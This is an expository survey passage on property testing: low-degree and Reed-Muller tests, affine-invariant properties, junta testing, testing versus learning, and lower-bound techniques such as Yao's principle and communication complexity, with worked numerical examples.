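Like the linearity test, the low-degree test is a component of probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs). According to the PCP theorem, every true claim in NP has a proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects any supposed proof at least half the time. In an ordinary proof, a few random bits could easily miss a single wrong step. The writer therefore encodes the proof as a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, as Wu explains in *Rubinfeld-Sudan low degree test*. For example, a million bits fit on a grid with 10 values for each of six variables. Some polynomial of degree at most 9 in each variable, and so at most 54 in total, takes exactly these values on the grid. Over a field 100 times larger than the degree, the encodings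 of two different proofs differ on at least 99% of inputs, even if the proofs differ in only one bit. But a dishonest writer may supply a table of values that doesn't come from a polynomial. The low-degree test catches this unless the table is close to a polynomial, in which case the verifier can correct the few errors by taking votes over random lines.

Rubinfeld and Sudan's analysis of the test applied only when the rejection rate was below about 1/d. Arora, Lund and others raised this limit to a constant, which was a crucial step towards proofs that a verifier can check with a fixed number of queries. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (2026) uses their version of the test, with its table of lines and its correction procedure.

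### What a low pass rate implies

Friedl and Sudan proved that if f fails the line-point test with probability δ below 1%, and q is at least a constant multiple of d, then some polynomial of degree at most d is within distance 4δ of f. Their theorem does not apply to a function that passes only 10% of the time. Raz and Safra later covered low pass rates by replacing lines with planes, which requires reading q² values instead of q if there is no second table. Arora and Sudan also covered low pass rates and kept lines, but they needed a field larger than about d⁴, which is 100 million elements for d = 100.

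*An Improved Line-Point Low-Degree Test* (Harsha, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) removed both drawbacks. It proves that if f passes with probability ε, then some polynomial of degree at most d agrees with f on at least a fraction ε − ε₀ of inputs. Here ε₀ can be any number above (d/q)^τ, where τ is a constant that does not depend on d, q or m. A pass rate of 10% over a large enough field therefore implies agreement on almost 10% of inputs. The theorem does not give a value for τ, so we cannot use it to calculate how large the field must be in a particular case.

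For two variables, their proof looks for a nonzero polynomial A(x, y, z) of low degree that is 0 at z = f(x, y) for many inputs. On many lines, the equation A = 0 then has a low-degree polynomial as a solution for z. The difficulty is to show that one low-degree polynomial in x and y solves it everywhere, and this can fail if the lines point in only a few directions. Take

A = (xz − C(y)) · (yz − R(x)),

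where C and R are nonzero polynomials. On the line x = u, the polynomial C(y)/u is a solution, and on the line y = v, so is R(x)/v, provided that u and v are not 0. But neither C(y)/x nor R(x)/y is a polynomial in x and y. The 2023 proof shows that such examples disappear once there are many more directions than the degree of A in z, and then extends the result from two variables to m.

The number of lines matters for a PCP because every line needs an entry in the second table. In m variables there are about q^(2m−2) lines, which makes the proof very long. In *On derandomizing the line-point low-degree test*, Harsha, Kopparty and colleagues (2026) show that the tester can use fewer lines when m = 2. If q is at least d² times a fixed power of 1/ε, the tester can use only the lines in any r directions, where r is also a fixed power of 1/ε. Average agreement ε on these lines implies agreement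 of at least a fixed power of ε with some polynomial of degree at most 2d. The degree in the conclusion must exceed d. For example, the function xy has degree 1 on every horizontal and vertical line but degree 2 overall.

They also found that the reduced test can fail in smaller fields. In a field with 2^20 elements, consider the lines whose slope belongs to the subfield of 1,024 elements, which are about a billion of the trillion lines in the plane. There is a function f that agrees with a polynomial of degree 512 on each of these lines at half the points, on average. Yet over the whole plane, f agrees with any single polynomial of comparable degree on at most on the order of one in a thousand points. The counterexample needs a field in which adding 1 to itself a few times gives 0. It is an open question whether the reduced test works in smaller fields without this property, and whether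 the positive result extends to more than two variables.

*Quantum Soundness of a Total-Degree Line-versus-Point Test* (2026) replaces the two fixed tables with two separate parties who share entangled particles. The test still forces their answers to fit a polynomial of degree at most d, but the guarantee weakens polynomially as m grows, while the 2023 guarantee for fixed tables does not depend on m.

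### Over two elements

If the field is {0, 1}, a line has only two points, and every function on two points has degree at most 1. Tests on single lines therefore accept every function. Since x² = x in this field, a polynomial of degree at most d is a sum modulo 2 of products of at most d different input bits.

Taking differences still lowers the degree, provided that each difference uses a new direction. The difference of f in direction h₁ is f(x) + f(x + h₁), and the difference of that in direction h₂ is

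f(x) + f(x + h₁) + f(x + h₂) + f(x + h₁ + h₂).

Taking derivatives of f at x in d + 1 linearly independent directions gives the sum of f over 2^(d+1) inputs, each of which is x plus the sum of a subset of the directions. These inputs form an affine subspace of dimension d + 1. The test picks a random such subspace and rejects if the sum of f over it is 1. For d = 1, x = 0 and f(0) = 0, requiring the sum to be 0 gives the linearity equation.

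The test can detect even a small distance from degree d. For example, the product of the first d + 1 bits is 1 on a fraction 2^−(d+1) of inputs, and this is also its distance from degree d. The test rejects this function when its sum over the subspace is 1, which happens exactly when the first d + 1 bits of the d + 1 directions form an invertible matrix. The probability of this is at least 28.8% for every d. For d = 9, the test uses 1,024 queries and rejects the function, which is at distance 1/1,024, about 29% of the time.

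The first analysis, by Alon, Kaufman and others, guaranteed only that a round rejects with probability at least of order δ/(d·2^d), which for this product is about one in five million. The test then needs of order d·4^d/ε queries in total. In *Optimal Testing of Reed-Muller Codes* (2009), Bhattacharyya, Kopparty and colleagues proved that a round rejects with probability at least 2^d·δ or a fixed constant, whichever is smaller. This is the right order of magnitude, because each of the 2^(d+1) queries hits an error with probability δ. The total falls to order 2^d + 1/ε. Ignoring constants, for d = 9 and ε = 0.01 this is about 600 queries instead of 236 million.

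Alon and colleagues had already shown that no tester can do better by more than a constant factor. The 1/ε term is the general lower bound from the first section. The 2^d term comes from the argument that rules out two-query linearity tests. Every linear relation that all polynomials of degree at most d satisfy involves at least 2^(d+1) inputs, so on fewer inputs, the values of a random polynomial of degree at most d have the same distribution as those of a random function.

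Most earlier proofs built a corrected function by votes and then showed that it was a polynomial. Bhattacharyya and colleagues use induction on n. They consider many hyperplanes, which are affine subspaces of dimension n − 1 that each contain half the inputs. If f is far from every polynomial of degree at most d on nearly every hyperplane, the induction hypothesis applies there. Otherwise, f is close to such a polynomial on each of several hyperplanes. The proof combines these polynomials into one of degree at most d and shows that f is close to it.

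For linearity, even a pass rate just above one half implies some agreement with a linear function, but the analogous claim can fail for higher degrees. Lovett, Meshulam and Samorodnitsky, and independently Green and Tao, found functions that pass the test for a higher degree d noticeably more than half the time, although every polynomial of degree at most d agrees with them on barely more than half of all inputs. Over the field of two elements, therefore, only a pass rate close to 1 supports the conclusion that f is close to a polynomial of degree at most d.

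### Other small fields

Fields with more than two elements but not many more than d fall between these two cases. The natural test reads f on a random affine subspace of dimension t and checks whether f has degree at most d there. If the field has q elements, where q is a power of the prime p, the smallest useful t is (d + 1)/(q − q/p), rounded up, because for any smaller t some function of degree above d always passes. For q = 2 this gives t = d + 1, as above. For q = 3 and d = 4 it gives t = 3, or 27 queries per round.

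Haramaty, Shpilka and Sudan showed that a round rejects with probability at least c(q) times the smaller of 1 and q^t·δ. The dependence on d and δ was optimal, but their c(q) shrank like the inverse of a tower of exponentials whose height grows with q. *Improved Optimal Testing Results from Global Hypercontractivity* (Kaufman and Minzer, 2022) raised c(q) to the inverse of a fixed power of q, so q^t + 1/ε queries suffice, up to a factor polynomial in q.

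The proof studies the set of subspaces on which the test fails. If this set is small, then for some input x it contains almost every subspace through x, which suggests that f(x) is wrong. Over the field with two elements, flipping f(x) changes the sum on every subspace through x and so repairs nearly all of these failures. Each flip lowers the rejection probability by an amount of order 2^d/2^n. If the test rejects with a small probability ρ, about ρ·2^n/2^d flips reduce it to 0, so f differs from some polynomial of degree at most d on a fraction of inputs of order ρ/2^d.

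A test can sometimes use fewer queries than it takes to query the whole minimal subspace. For non-prime q, Minzer and Zheng's *Optimal Testing of Generalized Reed-Muller Codes in Fewer Queries* (2023) shows that a test by Ron-Zewi and Sudan needs only (3q)^(s + O(1)) queries, where s is (d + 1)/(q − 1) rounded up. When q is a large power of 2 and d is much larger than q, this exponent is about half the exponent for the minimal subspace.

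### What symmetry contributes

A property chosen at random is almost certainly not testable. *Testability of Linear-Invariant Properties* (Bhattacharyya, 2011) cites a result of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron that a tester for such a property must read nearly the whole table. Linearity and low degree are testable, so they must have some special feature, and *Algebraic Property Testing* (Kaufman and Sudan, 2007) proposes that it is symmetry. If f has degree at most d, so does every function obtained from f by an affine change of coordinates, which replaces each input variable with a linear combination of the variables plus a constant. A property preserved by all such changes is called affine-invariant, and one that need only be preserved when no constants are added is called linear-invariant.

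If a function over the two-element field has degree at most 1, its values on the four inputs 000…0, 100…0, 010…0 and 110…0 sum to 0. Affine changes of coordinates carry these four inputs to every other set of four that the test uses, so this one constraint yields all the others. They can also carry any input to any other, so each input appears in equally many constraints, and errors cannot escape the test by falling on inputs it rarely checks. This takes surprisingly little symmetry, since there are only about 2^(n²+n) affine changes of coordinates, far fewer than the N! ways to rearrange a table with N = 2^n rows.

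Kaufman and Sudan prove a general theorem for linear-invariant properties that are closed under addition. Suppose that a constraint on k inputs and all its images under linear changes of coordinates together describe the property exactly. Under a mild technical condition, the test that checks a random one of these constraints rejects a function at distance δ from the property with probability at least the smaller of δ/2 and 1/((2k + 1)(k − 1)). For the four-point test for degree 2 over a large field, the second bound is 1/27, slightly better than Goldreich's 1/32. The general bound can also be much weaker than a specialised one. For degree 9 over two elements, k is 1,024 and the bound is about one in two million, while the specialised proof gives a constant.

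If the property is also affine-invariant, a single constraint is enough to make it testable, though the number of queries increases by a factor that depends on the field. Alon and colleagues had conjectured that, whatever the field, one short constraint makes a property testable if the property is closed under addition, its members differ widely from one another, and its symmetries can carry any two inputs to any other two. Kaufman and Sudan report a counterexample that they found with Grigorescu. It consists of functions of one variable over the field with 2^t elements, with values 0 and 1. These functions satisfy constraints on eight inputs, but any set of constraints that describes the property exactly must include some on a number of inputs that grows in proportion to t. The inputs are in effect strings of t bits, but the only symmetries are the maps x → ax + b, of which there are about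 4^t, far fewer than the 2^(t²+t) affine maps on t-bit strings.

Closure under addition excludes many natural properties. For example, x1x2 and x3x4 are each a product of two linear functions, but their sum is not. *Every locally characterized affine-invariant property is testable* (Bhattacharyya, Fischer and colleagues, 2012) drops this requirement. A constraint here forbids one pattern of values on k inputs, and a property is k-locally characterised if the functions that have it are exactly those that satisfy a set of such constraints. The paper proves that every k-locally characterised affine-invariant property has a one-sided tester that makes k queries and rejects each function outside the property with a probability that depends only on its distance from the property, not on n. The theorem requires that the field be the integers modulo a fixed prime, that the functions take only a fixed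 number of values, and that k not grow with n.

Local characterisation is also necessary for a tester that always accepts functions with the property and rejects every other function with positive probability. If the tester makes k queries, then every function without the property must have, at some k points, a combination of values that no function with the property has there. Together, these forbidden patterns describe the property.

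The theorem applies to any property that requires a function to be built in a fixed way from a fixed number of low-degree polynomials. Examples include being a product of d linear functions, the square of a polynomial of degree at most d/2, or a sum of two products of lower-degree polynomials. The theorem guarantees that each of these properties has a tester, but part of the proof relies on ergodic theory, which shows that the rejection probability is positive without giving its size. A user therefore cannot work out how many rounds to run.

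*Using higher-order Fourier analysis over general fields* (2015) later extended the theorem from prime fields to every fixed finite field. *A Characterization of Locally Testable Affine-Invariant Properties via Decomposition Theorems* (2014) gave a necessary and sufficient condition for testers with two-sided error. Alon and Shapira showed that a graph property is testable if deleting vertices never destroys it. The analogous conjecture for functions is that an affine-invariant property is testable with one-sided error, using a number of queries that may depend on ε, if every function with the property keeps it when restricted to an affine subspace. Bhattacharyya, Fischer and colleagues proved this for properties whose constraints have bounded complexity, a condition that every natural example they knew of satisfies.

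A property can have a tester whose number of queries does not depend on n even if it is not affine-invariant. One example is the set of k-juntas, the functions that depend on at most k input bits. The function x1 is a 1-junta, but a linear change of coordinates turns it into x1 + x2 + … + xn, which depends on all n bits, so the k-juntas are not even linear-invariant.

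## When is testing a function cheaper than learning it?

A learner, like a tester, reads values of an unknown function f. Its task is harder in that it must return a function h close to f, rather than a verdict. But it is also easier, because the learner may assume that f belongs to a known class (another word for a property), and any output is acceptable if f does not. A tester cannot assume this, because its task is to check it.

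Goldreich and colleagues showed that testing never takes many more queries than proper learning, in which the output h always belongs to the class. To test f at distance ε, the tester runs the learner with accuracy ε/2 and rejects if the learner returns nothing. Otherwise it compares h with f on fresh random inputs and accepts if they disagree on less than 3ε/4 of them. If f is in the class, h is probably within ε/2 of f. If f is ε-far from the class, h disagrees with f on at least a fraction ε of inputs however the learner behaved, because h is in the class. The inputs must be fresh because the learner may have fitted h to the values it had already read. The comparison takes on the order of 1/ε inputs. For ε = 0.01, the tester must distinguish a disagreement of at most 0.5% from one of at least 1%, and 2,000 inputs give the right answer about nine times in ten.

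If h could lie outside the class, it might match f closely even when f is far from the class, so a close match would not show that f is near the class. But requiring a proper learner, whose h must lie in the class, can take much more computing time. For example, there is a fast learner for functions that can be written as an OR of three ANDs of input bits and their negations, but it outputs an AND of ORs. Goldreich and colleagues show that no fast algorithm can test this class from random examples with an unknown distribution, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm.

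The theorem also relies on an efficient way to compare h with the unknown object, which may not exist for probability distributions. Given strings of n independent tosses of a coin, a learner can easily estimate the coin's bias. But a tester that must decide whether its strings come from independent tosses of some coin needs a number of strings exponential in n, because with fewer it cannot distinguish fair tosses from uniform draws from a random half of all n-toss strings.

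### Classes that are easier to test than to learn

Goldreich and colleagues give a simple class of functions for which testing takes far fewer queries than learning. It contains every function that returns 1 on all inputs that begin with 1, with no restriction on the other inputs. The tester queries the function at random inputs and rejects if it finds a 0 at an input that begins with 1. As with "always 0", 110 inputs are enough for ε = 0.01.

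A learner also has to reproduce the unrestricted half of the table, where no value gives any information about another. If these values are coin flips, the learner guesses wrong, on average, on half of the entries it has not read. To differ from f on at most 1% of the whole table on average, it must read 96% of the unrestricted half, or about 6·10^29 values for n = 100.

Testing can take far fewer queries than learning even when the class is not enormous. A linear function of n bits is the parity of some subset of them. Learning it takes at least n queries, because each value gives one linear equation about which bits are in the subset, and fewer than n equations leave at least two candidates, which differ on half of all inputs. The linearity test reads three values per round for any n. Polynomials of degree at most 20 in 20 variables have about 138 billion coefficients, and a learner has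 to determine all of them, while a round of the low-degree test over a large enough field reads 22 values. Under a cryptographic assumption, Goldreich and colleagues also construct a class that is easy to test but that no fast algorithm can learn.

### Juntas

To learn a k-junta, an algorithm must find which k variables the function uses. For k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, there are about 2.8·10^53 possible sets. Each query returns one bit, so identifying the right set with probability 2/3 takes at least 177 queries, a number that grows in proportion to log n. Blais (2010), in *Testing Juntas*, gives a query count on the order of (k log n)/ε for testing juntas by learning them first. A learner of arbitrary juntas must also find the value of f for each of the 2^k settings of those variables, which is 1,024 values for k = 10 and more than a billion for k = 30. A tester doesn't need to identify the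 variables or find these values, because any function of k variables is a k-junta.

For k = 1, a tester can use two equations, f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) and f(x)·f(y) = f(x·y), where x·y multiplies the strings position by position. The only functions that satisfy both are "always 0" and the functions that copy one input bit. The remaining 1-juntas are the negations of these, so the tester can check the equations on f and on its negation, using on the order of 1/ε queries. Blais notes that no such simple characterisation suggests a test for larger k.

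### Influence

A tester can check whether f depends on a set S of variables with two queries. It picks a random input x, replaces the bits of x in S with fresh random bits to get y, and compares f(x) with f(y). If f does not depend on S, the two values always agree. The influence of S is twice the probability that f(x) and f(y) differ. A fresh random bit equals the old one half the time, so the doubling makes the influence of a single variable equal to the probability that flipping it changes f. In x1 AND x2, for example, flipping x1 changes the value only when x2 = 1, so x1 has influence 1/2.

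A function is a k-junta if and only if the variables outside some set J of at most k variables have influence 0. If f is ε-far from every k-junta, then for every such J the check on the variables outside J finds a difference with probability at least ε. To see why, suppose the bits in J are fixed and f returns 1 on a fraction p of the settings of the other bits. The best function of J alone is wrong on a fraction min(p, 1 − p) of these settings, and the check finds a difference with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least as large. Averaged over the settings of J, min(p, 1 − p) is the distance from f to the nearest function of J, which is at least ε.

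Running the check on each variable separately would take at least n queries. Fischer, Kindler and others, who first studied junta testing in 2004, avoided this by randomly splitting the variables into blocks and checking each block as a whole. A k-junta depends on at most k blocks, however many variables the blocks contain. With on the order of k² blocks, a function that is ε-far from every k-junta probably has more than k blocks with influence above ε/k². Detecting this by checking every block repeatedly takes k⁴/ε queries, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

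### Blais's tester

Blais, in *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, reduced the cost to the order of k/ε + k log k. His tester randomly splits the variables into s blocks, where s is polynomial in k/ε, and keeps a list of influential blocks, which is empty at the start. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick a random input x, and form y by replacing every bit outside the listed blocks with a fresh random bit.
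2. If f(x) = f(y), go on to the next round.
3. If they differ, form an input that takes y's bits in half of the unlisted blocks and x's bits everywhere else. Its value differs from f(x) or from f(y), which gives a pair of inputs with different values that disagree in only half as many blocks. Repeat this until the pair disagrees in a single block, and add that block to the list.

The tester rejects when the list contains k + 1 blocks, and accepts if that has not happened after on the order of k/ε rounds. The search in step 3 takes about log₂ s queries, and the tester runs it at most k + 1 times.

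The error is one-sided, meaning the tester never rejects a k-junta. Each listed block comes with two inputs that differ only inside that block and give different values of f, so f depends on at least one variable in the block. Since the blocks don't overlap, k + 1 of them prove that f is not a k-junta. For k = 10, the proof consists of 11 pairs of inputs.

The harder part is to show that the tester keeps finding blocks when f is far from every k-junta. Once a block is listed, the tester holds all its variables fixed, not just the relevant one, and k blocks together might contain most of the influence. Blais proved that if the blocks are small enough, then with high probability over the random split, the variables outside every choice of k blocks have influence at least ε/2. Each round therefore finds a difference with probability at least ε/4.

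### Ten variables out of a million

Let k = 10, n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01. The constants here are only illustrative. The tester needs 11 successful rounds. Each round succeeds with probability at least 0.25%, so the tester needs at most 4,400 rounds on average. By Markov's inequality, three times as many, or 12·11/0.01 = 13,200 rounds (26,400 queries), are enough with probability at least 2/3. The lecture notes for the University of Washington's *CSE 522* also use the constant 12. A smaller constant would work here, since 5,200 rounds are already enough about 75% of the time.

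With 1,024 blocks, each search takes 10 queries, so 11 searches add 110. Searching the million variables directly would take 20 queries each time, or 220 in all, so the blocks save only 110 queries out of more than 26,000. If n grew to 10^12, the direct searches would take 440 queries and the block searches still 110. The proof may require more than a million blocks in this example, since (k/ε)² is already a million, and then the tester may as well treat each variable as its own block.

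At k = 10, learning is also fairly easy, because the table has only 1,024 rows. The tester's advantage is clearer at k = 30, where the table has about a billion rows and the tester needs about 75,000 queries by the same calculation.

### How close this is to the best possible

Chockler and Gutfreund proved in 2004 that every junta tester needs at least on the order of k queries. *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences* (Sağlam, 2018) uses communication complexity to prove a stronger lower bound, on the order of k log k, for testing whether f is the sum modulo 2 of k input bits. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (Bshouty, 2019) lists the same bound for k-juntas. Blais's tester therefore matches the lower bound up to a constant factor for fixed ε.

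Sağlam's result also shows that a smaller class can be harder to test. Testing whether a function is linear takes on the order of 1/ε queries, but testing whether it is linear with only k terms takes at least on the order of k log k. Bshouty and Haddad point out that in testing, unlike in learning, an algorithm for a class doesn't automatically work for its subclasses, and a lower bound for a class doesn't automatically apply to larger classes.

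Blais's tester is adaptive, because its list and its searches depend on earlier answers. For non-adaptive testers, Fischer, Kindler and others had an upper bound of about k²/ε queries and conjectured that it was optimal. Blais (2008) disproved this in *Improved Bounds for Testing Juntas* with a tester that makes about k^1.5/ε queries, and *Settling the query complexity of non-adaptive junta testing* (2017) showed that this is optimal, again up to logarithmic factors. Adaptivity therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of roughly √k, which is about 3 for k = 10 and 100 for k = 10,000.

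### Testing by implicit learning

Juntas are easy to test in one respect, because f may combine its k variables in any way. Other classes restrict how the variables are combined. A decision tree of size s reads one input bit at a time, uses each bit's value to choose the next bit, and ends at one of s leaves, which gives the output. The whole tree uses fewer than s variables, so it computes a junta, but most juntas on s variables have no decision tree of size s.

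*Testing for Concise Representations* (Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues, 2007) gives a general method for testing such classes. The method learns how f combines its variables without learning which variables they are. *Testing by implicit learning* (Servedio, 2010) describes it in three steps.

1. Split the variables into random blocks and find the influential ones, as in a junta test. Reject if there are too many.
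2. Draw random inputs z and query f(z). For each influential block, work out which value z gives to the relevant variable hidden in that block. The result is a short string, with one bit per influential block, paired with the value f(z).
3. Search all functions in the class on strings of this short length for one that agrees with every pair. Accept if there is one.

In step 2, suppose that a block has 1,000 variables, one of which matters. The tester separates the positions where z has a 0 from those where z has a 1, and checks the influence of each group. If only the first group has influence, the hidden variable is 0 in z, so the tester gets its value without finding its position. The function it finds in step 3 may be "if A is 1, return B, otherwise return the negation of C", where A, B and C are hidden variables in three blocks.

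This is enough because renaming the variables of a small decision tree gives another small decision tree. The search in step 3 covers only functions on the short strings, so the number of examples does not depend on n. A proper learner has to name the variables, which Servedio notes takes at least on the order of log n queries even for functions that copy or negate a single bit.

The method also works for classes whose members are only close to juntas. For example, an OR of s ANDs may use all n variables, but an AND of m variables is 1 on only a fraction 2^−m of inputs. Removing every AND of more than log₂(s/τ) variables therefore changes the function on at most a fraction τ of inputs. With s = 10 and τ = 0.001, this leaves at most ten ANDs of at most 13 variables each, so at most 130 variables in total. If τ is small enough, the tester is unlikely to query any input where the removal changes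 the function's value.

The tester has two-sided error, partly because it may reject a function in the class when two relevant variables fall in the same block. With 2k² blocks, the number Bshouty uses for subclasses of k-juntas, the probability that at least two relevant variables share a block is below 1/4.

### Reading hidden bits with the linearity corrector

Later testers read the hidden bits with fewer queries. The search for an influential block also finds an input v at which changing only that block changes f. Fix the bits of v outside the block, and let g be f as a function of the bits inside it. If the block has only one relevant variable, g equals that variable or its negation. Bshouty's tester checks that g is within distance 1/30 of such a function. Bshouty and Haddad then read the hidden bit with the corrector for linear functions. Let z be the input's bits in this block, and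 let r be a random string of the same length. If g is exactly the variable or its negation, g(r) + g(r + z) equals the hidden bit of z, because any negations cancel. If g is only within distance 1/30 of such a function, each r gives a vote on the hidden bit that is wrong with probability at most 1/15.

The tester must also check that f depends only on the hidden variables. This takes on the order of 1/ε random inputs, and reading k hidden bits for each input takes at least k/ε queries. Bshouty and Haddad avoid most of these queries by using sums of a few random strings as the inputs. The hidden bits of a sum are the sums of the hidden bits, so the tester has to read them only for the original strings. Any two of these sums are independent, which is enough for the check to work. Suppose f and the function of its hidden variables disagree on 0.1% of inputs. Fourteen random strings give 16,383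 nonempty sums, and the chance that all of them miss a disagreement is at most about 6%. For k = 10, the tester reads 140 hidden bits in total, instead of ten for each input.

This explains why their junta tester uses on the order of k·2^k + 1/ε queries. The first term comes from finding every relevant variable, since one of the k variables may matter for only one of the 2^(k−1) settings of the others. Ignoring constants, this tester uses fewer queries than Blais's at k = 10 only when ε is below about 1/1,100. Its query count also rules out any lower bound of order k/ε that holds for all ε.

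### Costs for small trees, formulas and circuits

The table gives the number of queries up to constant and logarithmic factors, with the value for s = 10 and ε = 0.01 in brackets. A formula is an expression made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, and a circuit may also reuse intermediate results. A decision list is a sequence of rules, each of which checks one bit and either outputs the answer or passes to the next rule.

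| Class | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Bshouty |
|---|---|---|
| Decision lists of any length | 1/ε² (10,000) | 1/ε (100) |
| Decision trees of size s, ORs of s ANDs, formulas of size s | s⁴/ε² (100 million) | s/ε (1,000) |
| Circuits of size s | s⁶/ε² (10 billion) | s²/ε (10,000) |

Bshouty uses Sağlam's lower bounds to show that his testers' dependence on s is optimal up to logarithmic factors for every class in the table except circuits. For trees, formulas and circuits of a fixed size, Bshouty and Haddad reduce the number of queries to the order of 1/ε when ε is small enough.

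These counts don't include computing time. The search in step 3 may try every tree or formula of size s on the short strings, which takes time exponential in s. For polynomials over {0, 1} with at most s terms, a later tester by Diakonikolas and others replaces the search with a fast learning algorithm, so its running time is polynomial in s and 1/ε, apart from the time needed to write down n-bit queries.

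The approach extends from hidden variables to hidden parities, but it requires many more queries. Servedio cites testers for classes of functions that depend only on the values of k unknown linear functions. These testers make a number of queries exponential in k, and even adaptive testers need at least on the order of 2^(k/2). For k = 30, 2^(k/2) is about 33,000, while k log₂ k is about 150.

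## How is it proved that a few queries cannot be enough?

A lower bound on queries must rule out every possible tester, including adaptive ones. The argument against two-query linearity tests did this by comparing a random parity with a completely random function, which have the same distribution of values at any two distinct nonzero inputs. Many lower bounds in property testing use this kind of comparison, and a theorem of Andrew Yao explains why it is enough.

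### Yao's principle

To prove that q queries are not enough for any tester, we must show that every randomised algorithm with q queries errs with probability above 1/3 on some function. By Yao's principle, it is enough to find a single probability distribution over functions on which every deterministic algorithm with q queries errs with probability above 1/3.

Raskhodnikova proves this with a matrix that has a row for each function and a column for each deterministic algorithm. An entry is 1 if the algorithm answers correctly on that function and 0 otherwise. A randomised algorithm amounts to a random choice of column, because it becomes deterministic once we fix its coin tosses. If every column is wrong on more than a third of the rows, weighted by the distribution, then any random mixture of columns is also wrong more than a third of the time on average. The mixture must do at least that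 badly on some row, so the randomised algorithm fails on that function. Goldreich (2016), in *Notes for Lower Bounds Techniques*, adds that the method is complete, meaning that whenever q queries are not enough, this can be proved with a single distribution. This direction is harder and uses von Neumann's minimax theorem.

The property "always 0" gives a simple example. Split the inputs into 1/ε blocks of equal size. With probability 1/2 the function is always 0, and otherwise it returns 1 on one randomly chosen block and 0 elsewhere. A deterministic algorithm makes the same queries whenever every answer is 0, and fewer than 1/(3ε) queries miss more than two thirds of the blocks. The algorithm must accept when every answer is 0, because otherwise it would reject the always-0 function and err with probability at least 1/2. It therefore also accepts more than two thirds of the functions that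 contain a block of 1s, and errs with probability above 1/3. Fischer's hybrids gave the same bound.

It is often convenient to use two distributions, one over functions with the property and one over ε-far functions. Suppose an algorithm accepts with probability a on the first and b on the second. If we choose the distribution by a fair coin flip, the algorithm errs with probability (1 − a)/2 + b/2 = 1/2 − (a − b)/2, which is above 1/3 whenever a − b is below 1/3. So we only have to show that no deterministic algorithm with q queries has a gap a − b of 1/3 or more. Each distribution may sometimes produce a function outside its category, as long as the probabilities of this under the two distributions, added to a − b, total less than 1/3.

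If the values at every set of q inputs have exactly the same distribution in both cases, the gap is 0, even for adaptive algorithms. An adaptive algorithm follows one path through a tree of queries. The probability of a given path is the probability that q particular inputs have q particular values, which is the same in both cases. If the distributions are only nearly the same, small differences can add up over the 2^q paths. Goldreich shows that an adaptive algorithm's gap may be up to about 2^q times as large as a non-adaptive one's.

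### Polynomials in one variable

Let p be a prime, and consider the property of being a polynomial of degree at most d, for functions from the integers modulo p to themselves. For any d + 1 different inputs and any d + 1 values, exactly one such polynomial takes those values at those inputs. If we pick one of the p^(d+1) polynomials uniformly at random, its values at any d + 1 different inputs are therefore independent and uniform, which is called (d + 1)-wise independence. The values of a completely random function at those inputs have the same distribution, so an algorithm that makes d + 1 queries accepts the random polynomial and the random function with exactly the same probability, however long it computes.

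We still need to check that a random function is far from every polynomial of degree at most d. Take p = 101 and d = 50. A function at distance less than 1/4 from a polynomial agrees with it on at least 76 of the 101 inputs. There are about 3.2·10^23 ways to choose 76 inputs, and a random function matches a given polynomial on a particular set of 76 with probability 101^−76. Multiplying these two numbers by the number of polynomials, 101^51, shows that the probability that any polynomial is this close is below 10^−26. A tester with ε = 1/4 therefore needs at least 52 queries to a table of only 101 entries.

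A simple tester nearly achieves this. It reads 51 values, finds the polynomial through them and compares it with f at four more random inputs. If f is 1/4-far from the property, all four values match with probability at most (3/4)^4, or about 32%, so 55 queries are enough. A learner can assume that f is a polynomial, so it needs only 51 queries, fewer than any tester needs.

The same reasoning works in several variables, because the values of a random polynomial of degree at most d at any d + 1 points are again independent and uniform. So any tester for low degree needs at least d + 2 queries, the number used in one round of Rubinfeld and Sudan's test. Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova (2005), in *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test*, credit the one-variable bound to Madhu Sudan, who took d to be half the size of the field.

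Goldreich gives a similar example for functions with values 0 and 1. Each of the table's N entries is the sum modulo 2 of a fixed subset of N/2 free bits. If we choose the subsets at random, then almost certainly no group of up to N/20 entries always sums to 0 modulo 2, so any N/20 entries are independent fair coin flips when the free bits are random. There are only 2^(N/2) such tables, and for large N a random table is almost certainly at distance at least 0.1 from all of them. A tester for this set of tables with ε = 0.1 must therefore read more than 5% of the entries.

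The tables of linear functions also consist of sums of free bits, but their entries at x, y and x + y always add up to 0. Linear functions are easier to test because their shortest such relation involves only three entries, compared with more than N/20 in Goldreich's example. *Some properties are not even partially testable* (2013) proves that properties with only long relations remain hard to test even if the tester only has to accept some of their members. If a property has at most 2^(N/64) members and its shortest relation involves a constant fraction of the entries, then any part of it that a tester can accept with a fixed number of queries contains an exponentially small fraction of its members. A single member is easy to accept, since the tester can compare f with it at about 1/ε random inputs.

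### Parities of exactly k variables

Comparing distributions directly is awkward when they are similar but not identical and the tester is adaptive. For the property of being the parity of exactly k input bits, Goldreich had shown that non-adaptive testers need on the order of k queries, but for adaptive testers he had proved only √k. Blais, Brody and Matulef (2012) closed this gap by a different method in *Property Testing Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity*. They showed that a tester with too few queries would let two people solve a problem by exchanging fewer bits than the problem requires, so no such tester exists.

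In this problem, Alice and Bob each have a set of k/2 + 1 numbers between 1 and n, where k is even. Their sets have at most one number in common, and they must find out whether they have one. They may toss coins that both can see, and they may err with probability 1/3. A theorem of Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger implies that they must exchange on the order of k bits if k is at most n/2. With a tester for parities of exactly k bits, they can proceed as follows:

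1. Alice forms f, the parity of the input bits whose positions are in her set, and Bob forms g in the same way from his.
2. Let h = f + g. A bit that is in both sets cancels, so h is the parity of k + 2 bits if the sets are disjoint and of k bits if they share a number.
3. Each of them runs a copy of the tester on h, using the same coin tosses. Whenever the tester queries h(x), Alice sends f(x) and Bob sends g(x), and both add the two bits.
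4. If the tester accepts, they conclude that the sets share a number.

For k = 4, suppose Alice has {1, 3, 4} and Bob has {2, 4, 7}. Then h is x1 + x2 + x3 + x7, and the tester should accept. If Bob has {2, 5, 7} instead, h is the parity of six bits. Two different parities differ on exactly half of all inputs, so h is at distance 1/2 from every parity of four bits, and the tester should reject.

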